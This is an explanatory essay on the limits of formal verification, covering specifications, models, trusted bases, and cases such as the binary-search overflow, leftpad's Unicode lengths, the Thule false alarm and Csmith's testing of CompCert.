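# What "formally verified" and "provably safe" do and do not mean

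## What is claimed when a system is called formally verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a model of a system meets a formal specification, usually with a computer checking each step. The system can be a program, a chip, a network protocol or a design that nobody has built yet. The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of the property to be proved. The model is a mathematical description of the program, the machine or their surroundings, and it stands in for the real thing in the proof. People who call a system "provably safe" make a similar but bigger claim, that logic can also rule out some kind of harm.

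The method goes back to the 1960s, when *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. Applying such rules to software of a useful size took a lot of work. According to the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, the first proof of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), took twenty person-years, and the proof of CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took six. Chip makers also verify circuits that engineers struggle to get right by hand, such as floating-point units, because replacing processors already in use is so expensive.

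Wayne, in *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, calls "correct" a dirty word in the field, because a proof shows that a system conforms to its specification and the client decides whether that amounts to correctness. Helwer (2018), in *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, goes further and says software has no inherent correctness, so a program that computes 1 × 1 = 2 is faulty only if somebody wanted a different answer.

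### One line of code, proved

Programs that search a sorted list often need the position halfway between two others. This function computes it, dropping any remainder from the division:

```
midpoint(low, high):
    return (low + high) / 2
```

Two conditions specify a function that takes low and high and returns a result. The precondition, 0 ≤ low ≤ high, is what the caller must guarantee. The postcondition, low ≤ result ≤ high, is what the caller may then rely on. Hoare wrote such a pair around the program, as P {Q} R. Queen's University's summary of Hoare's paper explains that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true on its completion. A program that runs for ever never reaches completion, so it satisfies every postcondition in this sense, and showing that a program finishes requires a separate proof.

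The proof is short. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least low + low and at most high + high. Halving all three shows that (low + high) / 2 lies between low and high. Dropping any remainder cannot take the result below low, because low is a whole number.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows by the rules. People who write proofs entirely or mostly by hand use a proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle, which has a built-in checker. Wayne points out that most users of formal verification never write a proof. They run automatic tools such as model checkers, which explore the possible states of a model, or SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. Many of these tools return a verdict without a proof that a separate program could check, so anyone relying on the verdict has to trust the tool.

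A test runs the function on chosen inputs and checks the results. For example, midpoint(2, 10) correctly returns 6. If low and high are 32-bit integers with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, the precondition allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 73 years to check them all. The proof covers every pair at once because it assumes only the precondition about low and high.

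But the proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers have no upper limit. Suppose low and high are both 1,500,000,000. In Java, a sum above the maximum wraps round to the negative end of the range, so low + high comes out as −1,294,967,296 and the "midpoint" as −647,483,648. About half of all permitted pairs go wrong like this. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its model of integers does not match Java's. Hoare recognised the issue in 1969. His paper gives one axiom for infinite arithmetic and a choice of three others for the result of max + 1 on a machine whose largest integer is max. A proof that relies on one of them may not hold under another. The mistake is still easy to make. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* contains a proof of binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, that assumes the same unlimited integers, and Joshua Bloch did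 not draw attention to the consequence until 2006.

There are two repairs. The author can strengthen the precondition to require that low + high stay within the maximum, or can rewrite the line as low + (high − low) / 2, which never forms the large sum. Notice, though, that a single test with two big numbers would have exposed the fault immediately. A test runs the real program, as a real compiler translated it, on a real chip. It covers one input where the proof covers every input, but it covers the machine as well. (The specification has a weakness of its own: a function that always returned low would satisfy it.)

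Even with the arithmetic corrected, the proof holds of the real system only if other things that it does not establish are also right. These make up the trusted base, which for the midpoint function includes the proof checker, the model of the programming language, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Large projects such as CompCert have a trusted base too. CompCert's developers wrote their compiler and proved it correct in Coq, then converted it automatically into another language, OCaml, so that it would run fast. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* says this left unproved the converter, OCaml's own compiler and runtime system, and probably the user's operating system and chip. The essay also argues, fairly, that the proof still removed the largest source of trouble, which was mistakes in the compiler itself.

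### Verification and validation

Engineers outside this specialty use "verification" more loosely and pair it with "validation." In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm suggested distinguishing the two by asking "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*).

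Standards bodies make the same distinction. In the current standard from IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, verification and validation determine whether each stage of development has produced what it was required to produce, and whether the finished product serves its users and their purpose for it. The international definitions of the two terms are nearly identical to each other. *Verification (glossary)*, in the systems engineering reference guide SEBoK, reproduces a definition of verification as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified (system) requirements have been fulfilled". SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as the same confirmation, but of the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The validation wording dates from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, which ISO's *Quality management*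 (2026) superseded in May 2026.

None of these definitions mentions proof. IEEE counts analysis, review, inspection and testing among the ways to verify and validate, so a supplier who calls a product "verified" may mean only that staff tested it against a list. Adding "formally" means that the evidence is of a different and better kind, but the claim is still that the product was built right, relative to a specification. Whether it was the right product to build remains open.

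### From the program to the world

The word "requirement" is ambiguous. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) defines it as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. This covers both a passenger's wish to get to the third floor and a rule about when a computer should switch off a motor. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the two in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (January 1997). Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled such basic matters.

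Their scheme has three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout, summarises. A requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption, K, describes how the world is whether or not anyone installs the machine. A specification, S, is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly, because it concerns only events and states in which the machine takes part. The three belong together like this:

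K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from what is on its left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E where Zave and Jackson write K, and insists that R must follow from the left side with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift. The passengers' requirement is that the car should stop at the floor they asked for, say to within a quarter of an inch. The computer cannot observe the car's position, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. So the specification is to run the motor upwards until the sensor at the requested floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. Two facts about the equipment connect this specification to the requirement. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor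 stops. The car therefore comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor.

Now suppose the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops. It halts almost four inches above the floor, and passengers trip. The software has met its specification throughout, and a proof that it does would still be valid.

Several separate links therefore run from the code to the passenger, and a proof of the program covers only one of them.

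| Link | In the lift | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The program, as modelled, meets S | The code switches the motor off when the sensor comes on | The program proof |
| The model matches the real computer | The processor executes the instructions as its manual describes | Testing, and trust in suppliers |
| K and S together imply R | The arithmetic with 8.25 and 8 inches | A further argument, which engineers can also make formal |
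| K is true, and stays true | The car does travel 8 inches | Measurement, inspection and maintenance |
| R is what people need | Stopping within a quarter of an inch is good enough | Asking the people concerned, and watching the lift in use |

The argument from K and S to R is logic, so a proof checker can check it once someone has written K and R in a formal language. Many projects stop at S and don't check this argument. Checking it is worthwhile because an error there can injure people as surely as an error in the code, but projects that do so still have to find out whether K is true.

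Logic is harder to apply to the world than to a computer. Jackson's explanation is that manufacturers build processors to behave, for practical purposes, as their manuals describe, while the rest of the world was not built to match a description. Even a term as familiar as "flight" is ambiguous in an airline's system, because it may or may not include cancelled flights. Each formal term about the environment therefore needs an informal explanation of what it refers to, and no proof can check that explanation.

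Domain assumptions also differ in how reliable they are. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose handbrake releases automatically. Some statements about the car hold by physical law. Others are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. Still others are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The computer can't reliably infer that intention from rising engine speed, because the air conditioner also raises engine speed.

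### Where the argument can fail

If we consider only the program and not its surroundings, an argument that it is verified has five parts: the program, the model that gives it a mathematical meaning, the property people have in mind, the formal statement of that property, and the proof that the model has it. Even if the program has no bugs and the property is worth having, the argument can fail because the model misrepresents the program, the formal statement doesn't capture the property, or the proof is wrong.

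A model is unreliable if it leaves out something that matters. The model of the midpoint function, for example, leaves out the limit on integer size. Researchers have also presented results about C programs using a model in which memory errors never occur, although attackers have long exploited those errors. Some assumptions are much harder to spot. C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, so an analysis tool that assumes one order may be describing a different program from the one that runs. Adding detail doesn't always help, because a model that includes everything may be too complicated for anyone to prove anything about.

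A formal statement can miss the property it was meant to capture. The textbook case is a specification for a sorting routine that requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same items as the input. A routine that always returns an empty list would meet it. Other properties are easy to state in English but very hard to formalise. For example, a faithful proof that a drone never enters a no-fly zone would need a model of its aerodynamics, engine, sensors and onboard computers.

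Proofs fail when the tool has a bug and accepts a bad argument. Verification researchers control this risk best, at least when the tool produces a proof that can be checked separately. A checker can be small, and different people can write their own and run them on different hardware. Models and specifications can't be checked this way, so people test them. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes how several groups tested their formal definitions of C on large bodies of existing code, and even on randomly generated programs, to see whether the definitions predicted what real compilers do.

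Helwer reaches much the same points by asking what one must assume before a proof guarantees anything. The specification has to match the idea in someone's head, the tool has to catch errors in the proof, and the model has to capture how anything that happens in the real world affects the program. Helwer calls these assumptions weak. They are weak compared with what ordinary testing would need to give the same assurance, which is to exercise every path through the code with every combination of values. But the assumptions about the idea and the real world are still very large in themselves, and they deserve most of the reader's attention.

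### The claim in full

An honest claim of formal verification names a property, an artefact, the assumptions and the tool that did the checking. For the midpoint function it might run as follows:

> The function midpoint, in release 1.4 of the source code, finishes and returns a value from low to high inclusive for all 32-bit integers low and high with 0 ≤ low ≤ high and low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647. The proof assumes a stated model of Java's arithmetic and a correct compiler, operating system and processor. A stated version of Coq checked every step.

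The claim is usually shortened to "midpoint is formally verified", which keeps the function's name and the fact that a proof exists. The short form omits the limit on low + high, so people who work with very long lists get no warning. It also omits the release number, which matters because a proof about release 1.4 may not hold for release 1.5.

The most serious omission in the phrase "formally verified" is which property was proved. It may be functional correctness, meaning that the program's behaviour agrees with its specification for every permitted input, or something as narrow as never dividing by zero. The proof may also cover much less than the whole system. Wayne describes three common and respectable kinds of partial verification. A team can prove some properties of its code, such as type safety. It can prove properties of some of its code, with a verified core inside ordinary software;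 the line between the two is the verification boundary. Or it can prove properties of a design, in a language such as TLA+, and then write the program by hand. "Formally verified" can describe any of these, as well as a complete proof of functional correctness.

A lift maker could prove the midpoint function correct, use it to look up maintenance records, and truthfully advertise a lift with formally verified software. A passenger would take this to mean that the car stops level with the floor, but ensuring that requires proving the motor controller correct and continuing to measure the brakes.

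## How can a system meet its specification and still be wrong?

Suppose the lift maker does prove the motor controller correct. The proof shows that the controller meets its specification, but whoever wrote the specification may have asked for too little, forgotten a case or described the wrong quantity. Early published proofs contain many such mistakes. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a survey, written with Lawrence Yelowitz, of faulty examples in papers and textbooks. Teachers were using many of these examples to explain how to specify and prove programs. Gerhart and Yelowitz came across the errors in their ordinary reading, without looking for them.

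### Sorting a list

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input does not help much. Given [3, 1, 2, 1], the program should return [1, 1, 2, 3], but it could return [0, 0, 0, 0] and still meet the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz credit Ralph London and Hoare with pointing out the all-zeros example. Several well-known proofs of sorting programs had required only ascending order.

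A sorting specification must require the output to contain each of the input's items the same number of times, as well as to be in order, and it is easy to get this slightly wrong. If the input is [3, 1, 2, 1], requiring "the same values" allows [1, 2, 3], which has lost a 1, and requiring "the same length and the same total" allows [1, 2, 2, 2]. Proofs about sorting usually rely on a few facts about rearrangement: every list is a rearrangement of itself, swapping two items produces a rearrangement, and a rearrangement of a rearrangement is another one. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed that "has the same total" also obeys all of these facts, so the facts are not enough to define a rearrangement.

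The condition that works is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs exactly as often in one as in the other:

```
ordered:      out[i] ≤ out[i+1]             for every i from 1 to length(out) − 1
permutation:  count(v, out) = count(v, in)  for every value v
```

For [3, 1, 2, 1], the second line requires two 1s, one 2 and one 3, and the first line allows only one way to arrange them. The same is true for any list of numbers. A program that meets both lines cannot lose, add or misplace an item, so any answer it gives for plain numbers is correct.

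A sorting program can meet its specification and still be too slow or use too much memory to be useful. It could try every possible ordering of the list until it finds one that is ascending. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so a machine that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. Another program might store all the orderings before checking any of them, and run out of memory. The specification doesn't limit time or memory. An author who wants a limit has to add it, along with a model of how much time and memory each operation uses on the machine.

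A subtler gap is that the specification doesn't require a stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. Suppose a clinic lists patients in order of arrival and then sorts them by urgency. Ali and Cy are equally urgent, and Ali came first. A stable sort keeps Ali ahead of Cy, but the specification allows either order, because both results are in ascending order of urgency and contain the same records. If the staff treat equally urgent patients first come, first served, a program that puts Cy ahead of Ali meets the specification but gives them the wrong order.

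Gerhart and Yelowitz explain that competent people left out the permutation requirement because it is messy to state and prove, while anyone can see that a program that only swaps items will never lose one. They don't object to leaving that part to inspection, provided the author admits that ascending order is only part of what "sorted" means.

### Too weak, or empty

A specification is too weak if it allows unwanted behaviour. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of a program that should split a number C into factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer finishes the proof, tries 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Requiring that neither factor is 1 still allows −1 and −14. Going beyond Smith's example, one could require both factors to be greater than 1, but this specification is too strong because no program can meet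 it when C is 7 or any other prime. The author must then decide what the program should do with primes.

Gerhart made a mistake of this kind in a doctoral thesis. The program was meant to generate magic squares, which are N×N grids filled with the numbers from 1 to N² so that every row, column and main diagonal has the same total. The specification required equal totals but didn't mention which numbers to use, so a grid full of zeros would satisfy it. Gerhart had become absorbed in a difficult proof and forgot the requirement about the numbers. Gerhart and Yelowitz also pass on a story about a professor who set the same incomplete description as an exercise. One student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros, and the professor was furious but had no grounds for calling it wrong.

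Their remedy is the "absurd program test", which means looking for the shortest program that meets the specification before trying to prove anything. If that program obviously isn't what anyone wanted, the specification needs more work. The test takes little effort and would have caught the empty list, the zeros and the factor of 1. But it depends on a reader who can recognise an absurd answer, so it works less well for an aircraft's control laws than for a sorting routine.

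A specification can also be vacuous, so that a program meets it without doing anything relevant. One of the examples in the 1976 survey, which James King had used to demonstrate an automatic verifier, concerns a program that tests whether A is prime. It is supposed to set J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal version has two parts:

- If J = 0, then no number from 2 to A − 1 divides A.
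- If J = 1, then I divides A.

A program that sets J to 2 and stops meets both parts, because neither "if" applies and "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The second part is also too weak. A program can set I to A and J to 1, declaring every number composite, and still meet it because every number divides itself. A corrected specification would also require that J is 0 or 1, that I lies strictly between 1 and A whenever J is 1, and that the program does not change A.

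The same rule of logic causes more trouble when the false statement is in the precondition. If one engineer adds low < high to the precondition of the midpoint function and another, who has the arguments the other way round, adds high < low, no pair of numbers satisfies both. Every program then meets the specification, including one that crashes, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The easiest defence is to ask for a concrete input that satisfies all the assumptions. If nobody can produce one, the proof may not apply to any input.

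### Cases nobody mentioned

Bertrand Meyer's list *The seven sins of a specifier* (1985) includes "silence", which is a feature of the problem that no part of the specification covers. Silence often involves a convention that programmers take for granted, such as that searching a table leaves it unchanged. Gerhart and Yelowitz found published specifications for search programs that left this out, so a program could satisfy them by writing the wanted item into the first slot and reporting that it had found it there. The sorting specification has the same weakness if "in" refers to the list as it stands when the program ends, because a program that empties both lists would then pass.

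The most closely studied case of silence in a specification is a text formatter by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming by action clusters* (1969), Naur used this program to illustrate a method for deriving programs systematically from their requirements, and argued that it was correct. The input is words separated by blanks or new-line characters. The program must arrange them in lines, breaking a line only where the text has a blank or a new line, filling each line as far as possible, and never exceeding a maximum length.

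John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart analyzed Naur's program in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). Many people at the time thought that proof had made testing obsolete, and Goodenough and Gerhart wanted to show that programs with published proofs still contained significant errors. They found seven errors in Naur's program, from minor to serious, according to Colyer's *On formalism in specifications* (2016).

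Some of the problems were in the specification. It had no rule for whether two blanks in a row ended one word or two, or for how a text ends. It also could not be met for any word longer than the maximum line, because the program was allowed neither to split the word nor to print it whole.

Other faults were in the program, and the argument for its correctness should have exposed them. The program had no explicit provision for stopping. It kept each word in a buffer until the next blank or new line arrived, so if the text ended with a letter, the last word was never printed. It also sometimes printed extra blanks and line breaks at the beginning. In the argument, Naur wrongly asserted that a blank or new line always came just before the first character in the buffer. For the first word, this is true only if the text begins with a blank or new line, which the specification did not require.

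Gerhart and Yelowitz put most of the blame on the specification, and what happened next supports them. In 1971 London corrected one error in the program and proved several properties of the new version, including that each word in the output has a blank or a line break in front of it. The program still lost the last word, which a simple trial might well have revealed. London had proved that the words in the output were output correctly, but not that every word was output. The missing permutation line left the same gap in a different problem. The specification was so loose that London's proof did not have to account for the word left in the buffer.

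Goodenough and Gerhart then rewrote the requirements in careful English, and Meyer examined the result. According to Colyer's summary, it contained six of Meyer's seven sins. For instance, it said that the output should match the input up to the point of an error, but not whether that point was the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer proposed writing the specification in mathematics first and then describing it in short, plain English, because formal notation forces authors to address questions they can skip in prose. That seems right but insufficient, since the prime test was already in formal notation and a machine had processed it.

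### Leftpad and the length of a string

A specification can also be complete, consistent and exact but describe the wrong thing. A good recent example is leftpad, a tiny function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Padding "foo" to five characters with dashes gives "--foo". Wayne's *Let's Prove Leftpad* describes a collection of formally proved implementations in many different proof systems. The collection grew out of a challenge in *The Great Theorem Prover Showdown*, where Wayne dared other programmers to match three proved functions and explained "formally prove" as "if there are any bugs _it will not compile_".

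In 2025 the programmer Luke Plant took that idea at its word. Plant, in *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad*, ran four of the proved programs on six short texts, padding each to a width of ten. The texts were mischievous choices, but all of them were legitimate. This is how many dashes each program added:

| Text | Wanted | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
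| Å, stored as A plus a ring | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| An Egyptian hieroglyph | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| A Hebrew letter with vowel and chanting marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| résumé, each é stored as one unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| résumé, each é stored as e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This happens because "length" means different things in different programming languages. The Unicode standard assigns numbers, called code points, to the world's letters, marks and other symbols, and what a reader sees as one character may consist of several code points. Haskell and Lean count code points, so the Hebrew letter with its marks has length 4. Java counts 16-bit units, so a treble clef has length 2. The Rust program, as Plant ran it, counted bytes.

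Plant admits that the comparison was set up unfairly. The Rust code left it to the user to convert a text into a list, and a different conversion would have given the same results as Haskell and Lean. Plant also had ChatGPT write a leftpad in Swift, with no proof, and it got all six cases right because Swift counts characters as readers see them. ChatGPT's Python version failed in the same way as the Haskell and Lean ones. The "wanted" column is also debatable, because Plant assumes that people use leftpad to line text up in a fixed-width font, where many emoji and Chinese characters take up twice the normal width.

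Plant reasons that at least one of the proved programs must be faulty, since they give different results. In an online discussion of the post, *Breaking "provably correct" Leftpad*, daxfohl (2025) replied that the proofs are fine and the specification was wrong, because it should have referred to the space a text takes up on the screen. daxfohl's account fits the facts better. Each program does what its specification requires, with "length" as its own language defines it, so the proofs established different theorems that sound the same in English. Plant more or less accepts this, and prefers "formally verified" to "provably correct" because it at least prompts people to ask what was verified.

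Wayne (2025), in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, treats the episode as an example of one of three kinds of failure. First, the proof may be invalid. A bug in the prover can cause this, although Wayne considers that far rarer than the other failures. Most provers also let users temporarily mark a statement as true, and somebody may forget to prove it later.

The second kind is a wrong property, and leftpad is an example. The proofs show that the result is as long as the requested length or the original text, whichever is longer, but users wanted columns that line up. Wayne gives several reasons why nobody proved alignment instead. The proof would require reasoning about Unicode, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. Alignment may also be impossible to express, since whether five vertical bars line up with five capital Ms depends on the font.

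Third, the assumptions may be false. Binary search works only if the list is sorted, and no leftpad can produce a text of 10³⁰⁰ characters, because no computer could store it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports another case, a buffer overflow in the software underneath a verified compression library. Assumptions can also stop being true after the program is in use, for example when a supplier changes a data format. Wayne therefore argues that verification can't be a one-off job. But a false assumption does not always mean a bug, because people sometimes make the proof easier by assuming more than the program needs.

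Wayne admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. The overflow in binary search could count as a wrong property, because the proof was about the wrong kind of integer, or as a false assumption that integers have no limit. The label matters less than knowing where the program is safe to use. But the 2025 post is incompatible with the old slogan about bugs and compiling.

### Smith and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith objected to the word "correct" in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war held in Budapest in the summer of 1985. The talk opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report because the system was new,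 international tension was fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Designers first model the problem, including some features of the world and leaving out the rest. They then write a specification, which describes the desired behaviour in the model's terms, and a program, which gives the steps for achieving it in the same terms. A proof shows that anything which follows the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore establishes that two descriptions based on the same model agree with each other. Smith proposes calling this "relative consistency" and dropping the word "correct" altogether.

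The computer, however, acts in the world, where it lands real planes and gives real drugs to patients. Whether the model fits the world well enough for that is a separate question, and Smith says no theory answers it. The model used by the designers at Thule did not include the moon. If they had written a formal specification, they would have based it on that model, and a proof would have succeeded without accounting for the moon.

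Smith argues that even careful specification writers will miss something, because every usable model leaves something out. His example is a refrigerator contract meant to be so exact that the buyer would be happy with anything delivered under it. The buyer would specify the temperature, volume and power consumption, but probably not that the refrigerator must not fire projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract would also be too strict, because a good refrigerator still gets warm if the owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, but nothing fills them in a formal specification.

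Engineers can improve on their first model, though, by describing the environment in more detail and then checking the description against reality. Zave and Jackson's scheme gives them a definite way to write the description, by making domain assumptions an explicit part of the argument. For Thule, a proof that the system reports only real attacks would have needed an assumption such as "every strong echo from this part of the sky comes from a missile". An astronomer who read that assumption might have objected to it. Smith concedes a similar point, remarking that trying to construct a proof forces people to spell out their model and often reveals mistakes.

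Writing down assumptions still requires someone with the relevant expertise. It works well for assumptions people are already half aware of making, such as a lift's stopping distance, but much less well for those that have not occurred to anyone. Validation is needed for these because they tend to emerge only when the system is tried in real conditions.

Smith also allows that people mostly trust programs because they have worked in their intended setting for a long time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. Smith argues that simulation is no substitute for this experience, because a simulation is also built from a model and will miss whatever the model leaves out. This goes too far, because engineers can feed a system with recordings from the real world. A month of radar recordings from Thule would have included the moon, whether or not anybody had thought of it, though recordings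 contain only what has already happened.

The reply therefore answers Smith's pessimism in some fields but not in others. It doesn't change the logical point that a proof relates a program to a model, and only evidence can relate the model to the world. How good that evidence can get depends on the setting. Smith accepts that some settings, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes coming in to land, are regular enough to model fairly well. In those settings, people can watch the system at work, survive its early mistakes and correct the model. This also happened with Thule, thanks to officers who knew things that were not in the program.

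The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield the United States was planning when Smith spoke, would have had no such period of learning, because its first full test would have been a nuclear war. Its designers expected to need at least ten million lines of code. Other systems under discussion were to make launch decisions within seconds, leaving no time for people to check a warning against other facts, such as where Khrushchev was. Smith suggested using treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down.

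## Does "formally verified" mean free of bugs?

A program with a valid proof may still crash or give wrong answers if its programmers left something out of their model of the computer, as the designers at Thule left the moon out of their model of the world. The best-known example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating.

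Jon Bentley proved the binary search in *Programming Pearls* correct and tested it, but an overflow in the line that computes the midpoint went unnoticed for twenty years. Bloch (2006) reported the error in *Extra, Extra* after the same mistake broke somebody's program. That mistake was in Bloch's own version, which was supplied with Java and had been in use for about nine years.

When a search runs from position 1.2 billion to 1.6 billion, the sum of the two positions is too big for a 32-bit integer, and the midpoint comes out as −747,483,648. No list has an item at a negative position, so Java reports an error. In C, the same line can have unpredictable results.

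Bentley's tests had little chance of catching this. It happens only in lists of about a billion items or more, a size that Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. Just above that size, it happens only when the search ends near the top of the list, because low and high must both be large.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct isn't enough and that it must also be tested. The repair supports this conclusion, because the corrected line that Bloch's post gave for C and C++ could still overflow. Bloch had to change it in February 2008, after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers overflows.

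### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued that no model could settle whether a program is free of bugs, not even one that corrected the kind of integer used in Bentley's proof. He was responding to a 1979 article by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who held that mathematicians trust a proof because their colleagues read and criticise it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. He agreed with their conclusion but thought their reason for it was wrong.

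In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract structure, like a triangle in geometry, so people can prove things about it conclusively. A program, in the sense that matters to its users, is part of a physical machine and affects what that machine does. People can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility".

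The argument applies no matter how good the model is. Even if Bentley's proof had used 32-bit integers throughout, the chip could still have had a design fault or overheated.

Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man. They said that verification researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs, and that Fetzer had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such promises in other words.

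Fetzer had some grounds for this. Hoare's 1969 paper called programming an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and a later exchange with a reader, Barwise showed that the dispute depends on what "environment" means. Fetzer is right that the deduction is impossible if the word means a real computer. The deduction is possible for a mathematical description of a computer, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it describes.

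Other critics accepted that proofs about real machines are uncertain but thought this mattered little. Barwise reports a reply by William Bevier, M. K. Smith and William Young, who traced the gap between mathematics and machine down to the individual logic gate. A physical gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding function in logic, but it comes so close that rejecting the comparison would mean rejecting physics too. They saw verification as a science that makes very accurate predictions about running programs. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that researchers had oversold verification and that Fetzer had failed to see that a proof can be good evidence without being a guarantee.

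Barwise himself answered that verification is applied mathematics and has the limits of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a satellite's orbit also depends on a model. Like Jackson, Barwise found computers easier to model than the world around them, and he thought Fetzer's worries were much better founded for a whole system, such as air traffic control.

Fetzer's stated position was milder than the article's reputation suggests. In reply to the ten, Fetzer denied having called verification useless, and objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. In an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) said the question was how confident people need to be in a system, and insisted that they can't know how it will perform without testing it.

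Few people who verify software today would disagree. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says the argument works only against somebody who wants to abandon testing. The developers of the seL4 microkernel, for example, still test its speed, the configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and whether its interface does what they intended. Paulson adds that testing can't replace proof. A driver who takes a car round the block can guess how it will manage a steep hill, but a computer that has worked well so far might still fail badly under one very specific condition.

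So Fetzer was right about the logic, but his point applies equally to bridges and satellites, and people rely on calculations about those. We also can't learn from his argument how often verified programs fail, or why. Researchers have since tried to find out by attacking verified programs and counting the faults.

### Testing a verified compiler

Compilers suit such a test because many teams have written one for the same language. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program finishes by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If most of the checksums matched and one didn't, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

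This works only if every program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that make a program meaningless, such as signed overflow, and another 52 where the compiler may choose among several options. Most of the work in building Csmith went into generating varied programs that avoid these behaviours.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 groups of compiler developers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, both major open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated at least one other.

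Six of the mistranslations found in CompCert, a verified compiler, came from its unverified front end, the part that reads the C program. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. It should have returned 1, for true, but the compiled program returned 0. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the rules for converting between integer types.

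Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a number too big for the field. The assembler, a separate program that processes CompCert's output, rejected it. This is much the same mistake as Bentley's, since the proof was about a machine with more room for numbers than the real one.

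Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which rearranges code to make it run faster, though it found bugs in that stage of every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find any mistranslations.

This is strong evidence, because the same tool tested both proved and unproved compilers and was designed to test the middle of the compiler most heavily. But it is still only testing, and Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result has no bearing on how well CompCert handles those. Paulson also cites these experiments, and says the evidence suggests that people don't discover bugs in verified code. That is slightly too generous, because the proof missed bad instructions due to a gap in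 the PowerPC model.

### Bugs at the edges

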